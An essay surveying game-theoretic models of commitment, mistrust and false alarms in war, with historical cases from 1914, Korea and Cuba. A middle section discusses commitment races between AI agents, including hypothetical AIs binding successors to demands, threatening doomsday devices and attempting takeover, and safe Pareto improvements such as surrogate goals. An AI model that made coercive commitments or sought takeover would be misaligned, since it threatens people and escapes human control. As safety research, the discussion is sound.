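In a war, unlike a failed negotiation, each side gets at least a chance of winning. Ahmer Tarar and Bahar Leventoğlu applied two-sided commitment to crises in *Public Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (2009). In their model, leaders make public demands and incur an audience cost if they settle for less. They found that war can be an equilibrium even when both leaders know everything about each other and can divide the prize any way they like.

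Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, each has an even chance of winning it in a war, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Each then values war at 0.4, so any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is at least as good as war for both. Suppose A publicly commits to accept no less than 0.55, and B no less than 0.50. These demands add up to 1.05, so no division satisfies both. If breaking their commitments would reduce A's payoff by more than 0.15 and B's by more than 0.10, each prefers war to any share below its own demand.

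Neither demand is extreme. If A alone had committed, B would have accepted 0.45 rather than fight, and if B alone had committed, they would have split the prize equally. Each side may have carefully chosen a demand that would leave the other better off than war would. Each side's mistake was to miss that the other was also committing itself. If A had known in time, it could have demanded 0.50 and got it.

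Knowing in time what the other side will commit to does not always prevent war. Suppose instead that each side expects the other to bind itself to demanding 0.65. A can then get 0.35 by giving in or 0.40 by fighting, so it does better by fighting. A more modest demand would not get A more than 0.40, so it may as well demand 0.65 too. B reasons in the same way, and they fight. Each side correctly predicted what the other would do, so this war involves no miscalculation.

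The same two sides could have settled, because if each expects the other to claim half, neither can do better than claim half itself. Tarar and Leventoğlu's model likewise has both a peaceful and a warlike equilibrium, and the balance of power doesn't determine which one the leaders reach. Both leaders would prefer a ban on public commitments, but neither gains much by refraining alone, because the other can then take the larger share.

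Tarar and Leventoğlu (2013), in *Limited Audience Costs in International Crises*, later found that audience costs can also reduce the risk of war, even when they are too small to make a leader fight who otherwise would not. The benefit comes from bargaining leverage, and the pledge need not reveal anything about resolve.

Fearon's example of two states dividing $100 shows how this could work, although the figures are not Tarar and Leventoğlu's. A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that B would accept $10 and a one-in-four chance that B would fight for anything less than $30. A does best to offer $10 and run a 25% risk of war. Now suppose that B publicly promises to accept no less than $30 and would pay a $7 penalty for breaking its word. Both types of B make this promise, so A learns nothing from it. But because of the penalty, the weaker type now needs $17 rather than $10 to prefer giving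 in to war. If A offers $17, it gets $69.75 on average, still with a 25% risk of war. If it offers $30, it gets $70 for certain, so it offers $30 and there is no war.

A modest penalty is enough here because it makes A's gamble slightly less attractive than the safe offer. The pledge must also be modest, because if B promised to accept no less than $35 with the same $7 penalty, A would again do better to offer $17 and risk war. The example works only because A has made no promise of its own. If A had already bound itself to keep $85, with a heavy penalty for taking less, it could have offered B at most $15. The weaker type of B would have accepted $15 before making its pledge but not afterwards, so war would have been certain.

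The two papers are therefore compatible. A public pledge by one side can discourage the other from taking further risks, but if both sides make pledges without knowing about the other's, there may be no deal that both can accept. A government considering a pledge would want to know whether its rival is about to make one too, which is hard to find out when both prepare their announcements in secret.

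### Commitment races between AI agents

Governments find it hard to bind themselves completely, which may be one reason they don't fight more often. This might be much easier for a computer program. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) asked what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) could change its own code so that it had to carry out a threat.

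Kokotajlo considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, with no regard for who started a dispute. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to believable threats unless doing so would invite too many more. Among such agents, he argues, whoever commits first controls what the others do. Each therefore wants to commit before the others, which leaves it less time to learn about them and to think.

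Whether an agent commits "first" depends on which commitments it has learned about when it makes its own, not on the time at which it commits. If two agents commit without knowing about each other's commitments, they can lock in an outcome that is disastrous for both.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies severely, but define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

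These definitions can easily conflict. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of a resource. A can use all of it, but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, because each then gets two-thirds of what it can use. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky split and B to the Nash split, they claim about 117 units between them, and each regards its own claim as fair and the other's as extortion.

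Kokotajlo was most concerned about agents that can predict each other's reasoning without any contact. Such an agent might become "updateless", holding to the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. He compared this to making many commitments at once. Because other agents can predict its reasoning, an agent can't bluff, and it is under constant pressure to commit before it has thought for long.

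Kokotajlo argues that even clever AIs that foresee the disaster might commit too early, because each gains by committing sooner, although they would gain collectively by waiting until they knew more. They may therefore be less wise when they commit than they will be later, when it no longer helps. He accepts that people are familiar with this problem and rarely fight ruinous wars over it, but argues that AIs might fare worse because people can't rewrite their own motives at will, an AI might be harder to retaliate against, and a threat might be so devastating that concern for reputation would not prevent it. He adds that brutal threats and costly fights do happen among people, especially where there is no authority above them.

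He also considers whether an AI foolish enough to rush into a commitment would fall for every other argument for acting before it's too late, and so be unable to harm anyone. He hopes so, but wouldn't rely on it.

Kokotajlo does not prove this argument, and he presents it as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held." He later called the problem one of the most important to think about, though he was not certain that it was a big one. Ellingsen and Miettinen's proof supports the claim that incompatible commitments lead to conflict. It does not cover a race to commit, because both players in their model move at the same time. To show that AI agents would rush, we would need to know whether they could bind themselves, how soon others could verify it, and how much they would lose by waiting.

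Verification is probably the most important of these. The danger is greatest when a commitment becomes visible only after a delay. If an AI could prove its commitment immediately, its rival would know in time to give way, and if it could never prove it, it would gain nothing by committing. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

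An AI that promises to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one encourages its rival to demand more, so each may prefer a commitment without such an escape clause. Schelling's buyer had the same reason not to leave himself a way out of his bet.

The ability to commit can also help AIs cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. If each could read the other's program, it could commit to cooperate only with a player that had made the same commitment. Neither could then gain by cheating. This works because both want the same outcome. Such commitments don't settle how to divide a prize when each player wants the larger share.

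### Making conflict cheaper without changing the bargain

One way around that difficulty is to leave the demands alone and reduce the damage when they clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they began with. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits Oesterheld and Conitzer with the first formal model, published in 2022. The two AIs with different ideas of fairness would only need to agree on something less destructive than war if they failed to settle, without agreeing on which idea was right.

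In the agenda's main example, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands half the influence over those values. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. They can't both get their way, so B destroys everything. Suppose each instead adds a clause that applies only if the other has one too. Their demands stay the same, but if they fail to agree, both try to take over without using doomsday devices, which is still a fight but a much less destructive one. They could go further by simulating a war and honouring the result. The agenda cites single combat as a historical precedent, but acknowledges important differences.

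Threats require a different device, called a surrogate goal. A designer could give an AI a new concern that matters to it slightly more than what it really wants to protect. For example, the AI might object a little more to someone displaying a particular meaningless pattern than to losing a data centre. A blackmailer would then do better to threaten to display the pattern. The AI would be about as likely to give in as before, but if it refused and the blackmailer carried out the threat, nobody would lose a data centre.

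This result depends on the demands staying the same. Making conflict less harmful normally makes people less careful to avoid it, which can leave them worse off, as in the game of chicken. When each driver loses 10 in a crash, the drivers in the earlier example crash one time in a hundred and average −0.1 each. If padded bumpers reduce the loss to 2 and the drivers behave as before, the average improves to −0.02. But with less to lose, each would drive straight half the time. They would then crash one time in four and average −0.5 each, compared with −0.1 without bumpers.

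An agent will therefore want some assurance that its rival won't use the safer arrangement to demand more. The agenda distinguishes two standards for this. Under the first, the rival demands what it would have demanded if the agent had refused to take part. Under the second, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known of the refusal in advance. An AI that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% had it known the other side would refuse, meets the first standard but not the second. Researchers have not settled whether the second is necessary.

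According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved results about when such improvements can be found. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under strong assumptions, each agent would choose for its own reasons to use one, and no agent would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded. They assumed that the agents commit independently, so none can influence the others by moving first. They also assumed that each agent can verify how the others' commitments would have responded to different commitments, and that no agent expects a rival who refuses the arrangement to bargain harder against those who accept it.

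In Kokotajlo's race, agents try to influence others by committing before they do, which violates the first of these assumptions. The agenda reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument may hold without that assumption, but says this needs checking. It also identifies a flaw in one of DiGiovanni and colleagues' algorithms, which is open to exploitation because it offers a rival the safer outcome unconditionally. The fix looks straightforward, but nobody has confirmed it formally. Agents might also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem, although the 2024 proof avoids this under its own assumptions.

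Even a perfect version would not correct a false belief about a rival's commitments, so the two sides would make incompatible demands as often as before, though with less harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use such arrangements by default but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely, because an early AI or its developers might rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. An AI may also have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment. Once it has the goal, it would mind seeing a threat against that goal carried out, which gives it a reason not to inflate its demands. It lacks that reason if it sets its demands first, expecting threats to fall on something it doesn't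 yet care about.

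## Models of fear, false alarms and wrong attribution

In the bargaining models, each side wants a larger share of a prize. War can also start between two states that want only to be left alone, if each believes that the other is about to attack or already has. Better information about resolve doesn't correct these beliefs, because a state that fears an attack already expects its rival to fight.

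### How much trust restraint needs

Economists often model this kind of fear as a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who doubts his partner will go after a hare. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) describe a version for two states, which can be read as a choice between arming and holding back. Mutual restraint is worth 1, arming alone gains a state *g*, which is less than 1, and holding back alone loses it *l*.

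| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | −*l*, *g* |
| A arms | *g*, −*l* | 0, 0 |

Each state here wants to match the other's choice, whereas in chicken each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *t*, holding back gives A an average payoff of *t* − (1 − *t*)*l* and arming gives it *tg*. A therefore does better by holding back if *t* is above *l*/(1 − *g* + *l*). If *g* is 0.5 and *l* is 2, A has to be more than 80% sure that B will hold back. If *l* falls to 0.5, A has to be only more than 50% sure. This is one way to express Jervis's point about defence, since a state that can hold off a surprise attack loses less by trusting the wrong rival. Analysts of the AI race have used similar trust thresholds.

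Both sides need this much trust. Suppose each state is either normal, with the payoffs in the table, or a bad type that always arms. If A thinks there is a 1% chance that B is bad, but B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is, B will arm. A knows this, so A arms too, even though both may be normal. Even when both trust each other enough, they may still arm, because neither gains by holding back if the other arms.

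Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish mistrust of a rival's aims from uncertainty about how the rival has interpreted one's own actions. At a security conference in 2022, China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, said China would "fight to the very end" if Taiwan seceded. The American side took this as an escalation, while the Chinese side maintained that he had only restated the existing position. Making the pledge more binding would not have shown the Americans whether China's position had changed.

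### Fear of the other's fear

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether careful calculation by two rational sides, and not just panic, could increase their fear of each other until a small chance of attack became a large one. He gives the example of an armed homeowner who comes face to face with an armed burglar. Both might prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

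With only two types of state, a small doubt need not grow. If 99% of states are normal, and a normal state needs to be only 80% sure that its rival will hold back, normal states can safely hold back. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that the result can be very different when states vary by degrees. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own political and economic cost of building, but not its rival's. A government that doesn't build while its rival does loses *d*, and one that builds alone gains a small amount, *μ*. If the rival builds with probability *p*, a government should build whenever its own cost is below (1 − *p*)*μ* + *pd*.

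Suppose, for illustration, that *d* is 12, *μ* is 0.1 and each government's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A government with a cost below 0.1 builds regardless of what its rival does, but only 1% of governments are this aggressive. The others know they face at least a 1% chance of losing 12, so any government with a cost below about 0.22 builds as well. That raises the share that builds to 2.2%, which gives slightly more reluctant governments a reason to build. The share rises to 3.6%, then 5.3%, and reaches 100% by the eighteenth round of this reasoning. An arms race is therefore certain, even though 98% of the time neither government is aggressive.

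At each step, the chain needs governments that are only slightly more reluctant to build than those before them. If the other 99% all had costs of 5 or more, a 1% risk would not persuade any of them to build, and restraint could survive. Baliga and Sjöström proved that an arms race is the only equilibrium, however rare aggressive governments are, if the chance that a rival's cost is below *c*, multiplied by *d*, is at least *c* for every possible cost *c*. Otherwise restraint is possible if *μ* is small enough. They also found that the chain can't start if both sides know that one of them is not aggressive.

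Talking can help. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, each government first sends either a friendly or a hostile message. Governments that are fairly tough, but would hold back if they were sure their rival would, send the hostile one. If both messages are hostile, each government recognises that the other is of this type, and neither builds. All other governments send the friendly message, including the aggressive ones, which are lying. After two friendly messages, the peaceful governments hold back and accept a small risk that the other has lied. If the messages differ, both governments build. Because the fairly tough governments are no longer in the friendly group, fear of the aggressive ones can't spread through them to the peaceful ones. If aggressive governments are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

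Some states do lie. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1935 naval accord, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one, as a promise Hitler did not intend to keep. They also point out that talk can't help if the fear is of a false alarm, as in a formal model by Schelling in which either side may attack by mistake. Even a government that is honest about its intentions can't promise that its radar will never fail.

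### Binding oneself to arm or to hold back

Irreversible arming and irreversible restraint have opposite effects in a stag hunt. Suppose A moves first and B sees A's move. If A arms permanently, even a normal B will arm, and both get 0. If A instead gives up the option to arm, a normal B also holds back and both get 1. A bad B arms anyway, and A loses *l*.

With *l* at 2, A gains on average from binding itself to restraint if it is more than two-thirds sure that B is normal. That is less than the 80% it needed when both moved at once, because A can no longer hope to arm while B holds back. But if there is a 10% chance that a normal B will mistake the restraint for arming, A needs to be about 74% sure.

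The case for permanent arming is stronger in a game of chicken, where a player is less inclined to be hostile if it expects the other side to be hostile, as *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* explains.

The purpose of binding restraint is to reassure a rival that one does not intend to attack. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) models how states can do this with costly signals, and applies the model to Mikhail Gorbachev's policies at the end of the Cold War. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

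A simple example, which is not Kydd's, shows why the size of a concession matters. Suppose A can destroy weapons that it would need for an attack, and loses *s* if it later needs them. A predatory A always needs them, because it plans to attack, while a peaceful A needs them only if B is predatory. Either type of A gains 10 if B lowers its guard in response, which only a peaceful B will do.

If A is 70% sure that B is peaceful, the concession is worth 7 − 0.3*s* on average to a peaceful A and 7 − *s* to a predatory A. Only a peaceful A will make a concession with *s* between 7 and about 23, so such a concession shows that A is peaceful. A predatory A would also make a smaller concession, and neither type would make a larger one.

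If A's trust in B is only 40%, the range shrinks to between 4 and 6.7. B also has to know how much A trusts it. A concession of 5 proves that A is peaceful if A's trust is 40%. It doesn't if A's trust is 70%, because a predatory A would then make the same concession to get B to lower its guard.

The concession reassures B because it is hard to reverse. If A could quietly rebuild the weapons, so that a predator lost only 2 by making a nominal concession of 10, predators would make it too and B would learn nothing. Irreversibility therefore reduces miscalculation about A's intentions, but it also makes A's mistakes about B harder to undo. A peaceful state that is 70% sure its rival is peaceful too gains 4 on average from a concession of 10, but it has a 30% chance of losing 10 to a predator and can't take the concession back.

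Offensive realists in international relations theory believe that states have to assume the worst about each other, which would leave little room for reassurance. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and reported strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

Kydd also concluded, from a model in which states interact only once, that conflicts between two peaceful states are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that this need not hold when states interact repeatedly. A state that doesn't know its rival has misread one of its actions may take the rival's response for unprovoked hostility and respond in kind. A single misreading can then lead to long or even permanent conflict, and the chance of this can remain substantial even as misreadings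 become extremely rare. If both states know what each has seen, cooperation eventually returns. A concession that both can verify is therefore safer than one that each must interpret for itself.

### When the attacker may be someone else

In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, the Defense Department discovered that hackers were taking sensitive data from military networks. The intrusions appeared to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

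*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) cites this case and examines how to deter attackers who may be hard to identify. In its model, one of several potential attackers may get a chance to attack. The defender sees an imperfect signal and decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. She may miss an attack, blame the wrong party or respond to an attack that never happened.

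These errors link the behavior of otherwise unrelated attackers. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more often too. Some attackers also try to get others blamed. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

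Baliga and colleagues compared a defender who decides after seeing the signal with one who can commit to a rule in advance. They proved that no potential attacker attacks more often when the defender can commit. They also proved that she should commit to retaliate more after at least some signals, though she may do better to retaliate less after others.

In the example, one attacker gets an opportunity to attack half the time. An attack is worth either 0.25 or 1 to him, with equal probability, and retaliation would lower his payoff by 1. The defender sees no sign of attack, a weak sign or a strong sign. A weak sign appears a third of the time whether or not there is an attack, so she learns nothing from it. A strong sign appears after half of all attacks, but also one time in six when there is no attack.

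The first two rows of the table describe the outcomes in their example. The last row applies the same figures to a rule of retaliating after any sign, which is not in their example. The rates of mistaken retaliation follow from the figures.

| Defender's rule | Retaliates after a weak sign | Retaliates after a strong sign | Chance of attack | Chance of mistaken retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
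| No commitment | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Best commitment | Never | 75% | 25% | 9.4% |
| Blanket rule | Always | Always | 25% | 37.5% |

Attacking adds 1/3 to the probability of a strong sign, so a 75% chance of retaliation after a strong sign raises the attacker's expected punishment by 0.25. That is just enough to deter him when an attack is worth 0.25, but no rule deters him when it is worth 1. The blanket rule therefore prevents no more attacks than the best rule, but leads to four times as many mistaken retaliations.

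Even under the best rule, half of all retaliation is mistaken, compared with 37.5% when the defender can't commit. The defender still makes fewer mistakes in total because she retaliates much less often. But as deterrence succeeds, a larger share of the remaining alarms are false, so a response that was reasonable when attacks were common may no longer be. Baliga and colleagues raise this objection to a proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory. In their policy article *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), they recommended aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it isn't.

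Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in their model, but greater certainty about who attacked can weaken it if the defender can't commit to a retaliation rule in advance. For example, if American analysts identify a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, they will hesitate to retaliate when an attack seems to come from North Korea but lacks the code. In a numerical version of this example, the chance of attack rises from a quarter to a third. A defender who could commit to a rule would avoid this problem by committing to ignore the missing code.

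Commitment also helps with the choice of weapon. If the defender acquires a milder means of retaliation, she may be tempted to use it whenever she is unsure who attacked, which may weaken deterrence. This qualifies Schelling's advice to divide threats into small steps, at least when the attacker is hard to identify.

These results are based on the assumptions that mistaken retaliation carries a fixed penalty and that the innocent party doesn't strike back. Those assumptions may be tolerable for a minor cyberattack, but they are poor ones for nuclear weapons, where a mistaken response could start the war that the rule was meant to prevent.

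### Automatic retaliation and false alarms

In an illustrative example, a state faces a 1% chance of nuclear attack each year, which an automatic retaliation device would cut to 0.2%. But the state's warning system also produces two false alarms a year, and each would trigger the device with probability *e*. With the device, the yearly risk of war is about 0.2% + 2*e*, so the device lowers the risk only if *e* is below 0.4%, meaning that fewer than one false alarm in 250 triggers it. The risk falls to 0.4% if *e* is 0.1%, but rises to 2.2% if *e* is 1%.

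It would be very hard to show that a device met this standard. To be 95% confident that *e* was below 0.4%, the device would have to go through about 750 real false alarms in a row without triggering, which would take about 375 years. Engineers could run simulated alarms much faster, but only for the kinds of failure they had thought of.

The comparison so far assumes that people never launch by mistake. If officers without the device would launch in response to a false alarm with probability *h*, the original risk is 1% + 2*h*, and automation is safer if *e* is below 0.4% + *h*. A hasty or badly informed chain of command might therefore be worse than a good machine. A Soviet officer correctly judged an alarm to be false in 1983, but one correct judgement is little evidence about *h*. Partly automatic systems, such as the Soviet Perimeter, would need their own estimate.

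People can also take account of circumstances that a machine may not have been built to consider. Because the device deters most attacks, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, compared with about one in 200 without it. An officer who knows this has good reason to doubt an alarm in a quiet year. In a crisis, attacks become more likely, but troops on alert may also produce more false alarms, and a yearly average is a poor guide to how often either will happen.

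The 0.2% figure also assumes that Kahn's condition holds and the rival knows about the device. But a rival that knows about the device may fear that it will go off by accident. That fear would give the rival a new reason to strike first, so the chance of attack might not fall as far as 0.2%. The example also treats every war as equally bad. After a small or accidental attack, a government might choose a limited response or none, but the device would remove that choice.

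Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* called instead for forces that could survive an attack and "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when a warning comes in. A government with such forces can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, and its rival has less to gain by striking first. Suppose that such forces, under human control, cut the yearly chance of attack to 0.5%, and that officers respond to one false alarm in 2,000. The total risk is then 0.6%. The automatic device deters more attacks, but it would be safer only if fewer than one false alarm in 500 triggered it.

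## Historical crises: 1914, Korea, Cuba and the Soviet Perimeter system

Historical research can show which mistakes leaders made, and whether a binding commitment caused or corrected them. Historians have to infer what each side believed from telegrams, diaries and minutes, whereas someone writing a formal model chooses those beliefs.

### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. Austria-Hungary set out to punish Serbia, with German support. Russia backed Serbia, France backed Russia, and by early August five great powers were at war.

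The German war plan was the least reversible commitment in the 1914 crisis. Germany could mobilise (call up its reservists and move them to the frontier by rail) faster than Russia could. The Schlieffen Plan used this head start to send most of the army west and defeat France before the Russians were ready. Once Russia began to mobilise, Germany couldn't wait to see what happened, because each day of delay made the plan less likely to work. The plan also required an attack on the Belgian city of Liège within days, so the German army, unlike the others, could not mobilise and then stand still. The army kept the planned attack secret even from most of its own government.

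On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war. He told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east instead. Moltke answered that it couldn't be done. The staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern campaign the year before.

The historian Barbara Tuchman wrote that Europe's leaders tried to back away, "but the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". Marc Trachtenberg quotes this passage and disputes it in an essay for *New Light on 1914?*, by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017). If the schedules trapped leaders who hadn't understood them, then the fatal error was about a commitment, since Russia mobilised without realising what this would trigger in Germany. Trachtenberg argues that the Russians, like everyone else, knew that matters could escalate very quickly if Germany responded.

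His evidence is that the Russians tried to hide what they were doing. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided on measures that would let it mobilise faster later, and hoped to keep them secret. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm an enemy's fears in the meantime. On 29 July the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. This behaviour makes much more sense if the Russians wanted to get as far as possible before setting off the German plan than if they thought mobilisation was harmless.

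Politicians also overrode their generals. The Tsar approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening and ordered it again the next day. President Poincaré kept French troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no accidental clash could make France look like the aggressor (*The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, 1914-1918-online). The schedules put leaders under great pressure, but the decision remained theirs until the last days.

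Berlin's clearest mistake was about Russian resolve. German leaders hoped to confine the war to Austria and Serbia, and Trachtenberg argues that they persisted for so long because they thought the Russians were bluffing. On 29 July, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria. At three the next morning he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement. Russia's costly military step had corrected Berlin's mistake, as Schelling's theory predicts. But Russia ordered general mobilisation later that day, and once Berlin learned of this, it was too late to negotiate.

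Britain's warning came late too. On 29 July the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told Germany that Britain would probably intervene in a continental war. Two days later he was ready to promise that if Germany made a reasonable proposal and France and Russia rejected it, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. Luigi Albertini, who wrote a major history of the war's origins, regretted that Grey had not acted six or seven days earlier.

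Trachtenberg thinks it is largely right that mobilisation cut short a peace process that was about to succeed, but he points out that leaders became interested in a settlement only because the military measures had made war a real danger. The same measures could also persuade a rival that war was coming anyway and that it was better to fight now than later. Russia's mobilisation corrected Germany's belief about Russian resolve but also strengthened German fears about Russian intentions, and Bethmann felt both effects on the night of 29 July.

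Other historians doubt that misjudging Russia mattered much. In the same forum, Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one because it wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. On this view, the order in which the armies mobilised matters little. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) quotes a 1918 conversation in which Bethmann gave this view some support. "In a certain sense it was a preventive war," he said, because the generals had claimed that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but would not be able to in two years' time. This would make 1914 mainly a commitment problem, since Russia could not have made a binding promise in 1914 not to use its strength in 1917.

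Trachtenberg answers that French and Russian officers thought in similar terms. On 30 July the French general Édouard de Castelnau wrote that strategically France would never find a better occasion. Copeland replies that France and Russia mobilised only because they believed, correctly, that Germany was set on war. Bethmann's telegram to Vienna is hard to reconcile with a firm wish for war. But he also wanted Russia to take the blame if war came, so the telegram alone can't settle whether Germany was set on war.

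All these plans rested on beliefs about how the fighting would go. According to Van Evera (1984), Europeans increasingly expected the attacker to win quickly, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defence. In Jervis's terms, this belief made their security dilemma worse than their weapons alone would have. But Trachtenberg notes that as early as 1905 Moltke predicted that a war with France alone would be long and exhausting. He kept a plan that depended on speed even though he doubted that speed would bring victory.

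### Korea, autumn 1950

By the end of September 1950, American-led United Nations forces had driven the North Korean army back to the 38th parallel, the line it had crossed in June. President Truman had to decide whether to stop there or occupy the North. His orders to the commander in Korea, General Douglas MacArthur, allowed operations north of the parallel as long as neither China nor the Soviet Union had sent in major forces, announced that it would, or threatened to oppose those operations.

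Shortly after midnight on 3 October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. Zhou said China would enter the war if American troops crossed the parallel, but would not object to South Korean troops crossing alone. The message reached Washington within hours. It looks very much like the threat that MacArthur's orders described, yet American troops crossed the parallel a few days later.

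American officials had reasons to doubt the warning. The United States had no diplomatic relations with Beijing, so the warning came through an intermediary whom American leaders considered too friendly to the Chinese Communists. The UN General Assembly was about to vote on a resolution supporting a unified Korea, and Zhou might have been trying to influence the vote. American officials also thought China had missed its best chance to intervene, in the summer, when an attack could have driven the UN forces into the sea. On 12 October the CIA judged that China probably would not intervene that year. Three days later MacArthur told Truman there was very little chance of it.

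Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu River into Korea on 19 October. They attacked South Korean and American units, then broke off in early November. MacArthur launched what he hoped would be a final offensive on 24 November, and a Chinese army of around 300,000 drove his forces out of North Korea.

Fearon's argument about cheap talk explains part of this. A bluffing China would have had good reason to send the same message. If Washington had put the chance of Chinese intervention at one in five, and a bluffing China was half as likely to issue the warning as one that meant it, the warning should have raised the estimate to one in three. Doubt was reasonable, but a one-in-three chance of war with China was still a strong argument for stopping. American officials could have been right that the warning was probably a bluff and still made a mistake by treating it as certainly one.

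China's warning was only verbal, so its leaders could have taken it back. Its troops in Manchuria were easier to see, but they might have been there to defend the border. China committed itself irreversibly when it sent an army across the Yalu, but it moved the troops at night and hid them during the day. This secrecy gave China the advantage of surprise but meant that the crossing could not deter the Americans. If the same divisions had crossed openly before the Americans reached the 38th parallel, Truman would have had better evidence of China's intentions than Panikkar's telegram, but American aircraft could have bombed the exposed troops.

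Chinese leaders also doubted what Washington said about its intentions. American officials thought they could reassure China by promising not to cross the Yalu, but to Beijing, an American army approaching Manchuria, with an American fleet already in the Taiwan Strait, looked like the start of something larger. No automatic device forced the Americans to keep advancing either. After the first Chinese attacks, they had more than two weeks to halt at a shorter, more defensible line, and the British government proposed a buffer zone.

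Historians still disagree about how firm China's resolve was when Zhou spoke. Some believe that China would have stayed out if the Americans had stopped at the parallel. Others hold that Mao Zedong already wanted to fight, for China's security and the prestige of its revolution, so stopping might only have postponed the war. Chinese and Soviet records show that Mao's colleagues were divided in early October, and that he hesitated again when Stalin held back air support. If China's government had not yet made an irrevocable decision, Zhou could hardly have given Washington proof of one.

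### Cuba, 1962

The Cuban missile crisis began with a commitment that came too late. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned publicly that the United States would not accept Soviet offensive missiles in Cuba. He did not expect the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to send any, so the warning seemed to carry little risk. But Khrushchev had decided months earlier to send them, and the first missiles arrived that September.

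On 16 October, the day he learned of the missiles in Cuba, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said the month before that he didn't care. Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would be dangerous. His earlier statement had created an audience cost that he had not meant to incur. Khrushchev had also misjudged American resolve, since he expected that Kennedy would have to accept the missiles once they were in place.

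Kennedy demanded on television on 22 October that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. He also announced a naval "quarantine", a blockade against further weapons, which began two days later. The demand was public and hard to withdraw, but the quarantine left him many choices. Soviet ships carrying weapons turned back. Kennedy let a tanker through, and he could have stopped more ships or fewer as the crisis went on. Together, the demand and the quarantine gave Khrushchev what Schelling called the last clear chance, with several days to take it.

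On 27 October events went beyond what either leader had ordered. A Soviet air-defence unit in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval, killing the pilot. Another U-2 strayed over eastern Siberia, and Soviet fighters went after it. The American fighters sent from Alaska to protect it carried nuclear-armed missiles. Near the quarantine line, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow. By some accounts its captain thought that war might have started and wanted to ready the torpedo until fellow officers, among them Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him. Witnesses disagreed about how close he came.

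Kennedy and his advisers agreed that if a U-2 were shot down, they would attack the site responsible. When one was shot down four days later, Kennedy waited. If the agreed response had been automatic, American aircraft would have bombed a Soviet unit over an act that Khrushchev had not ordered.

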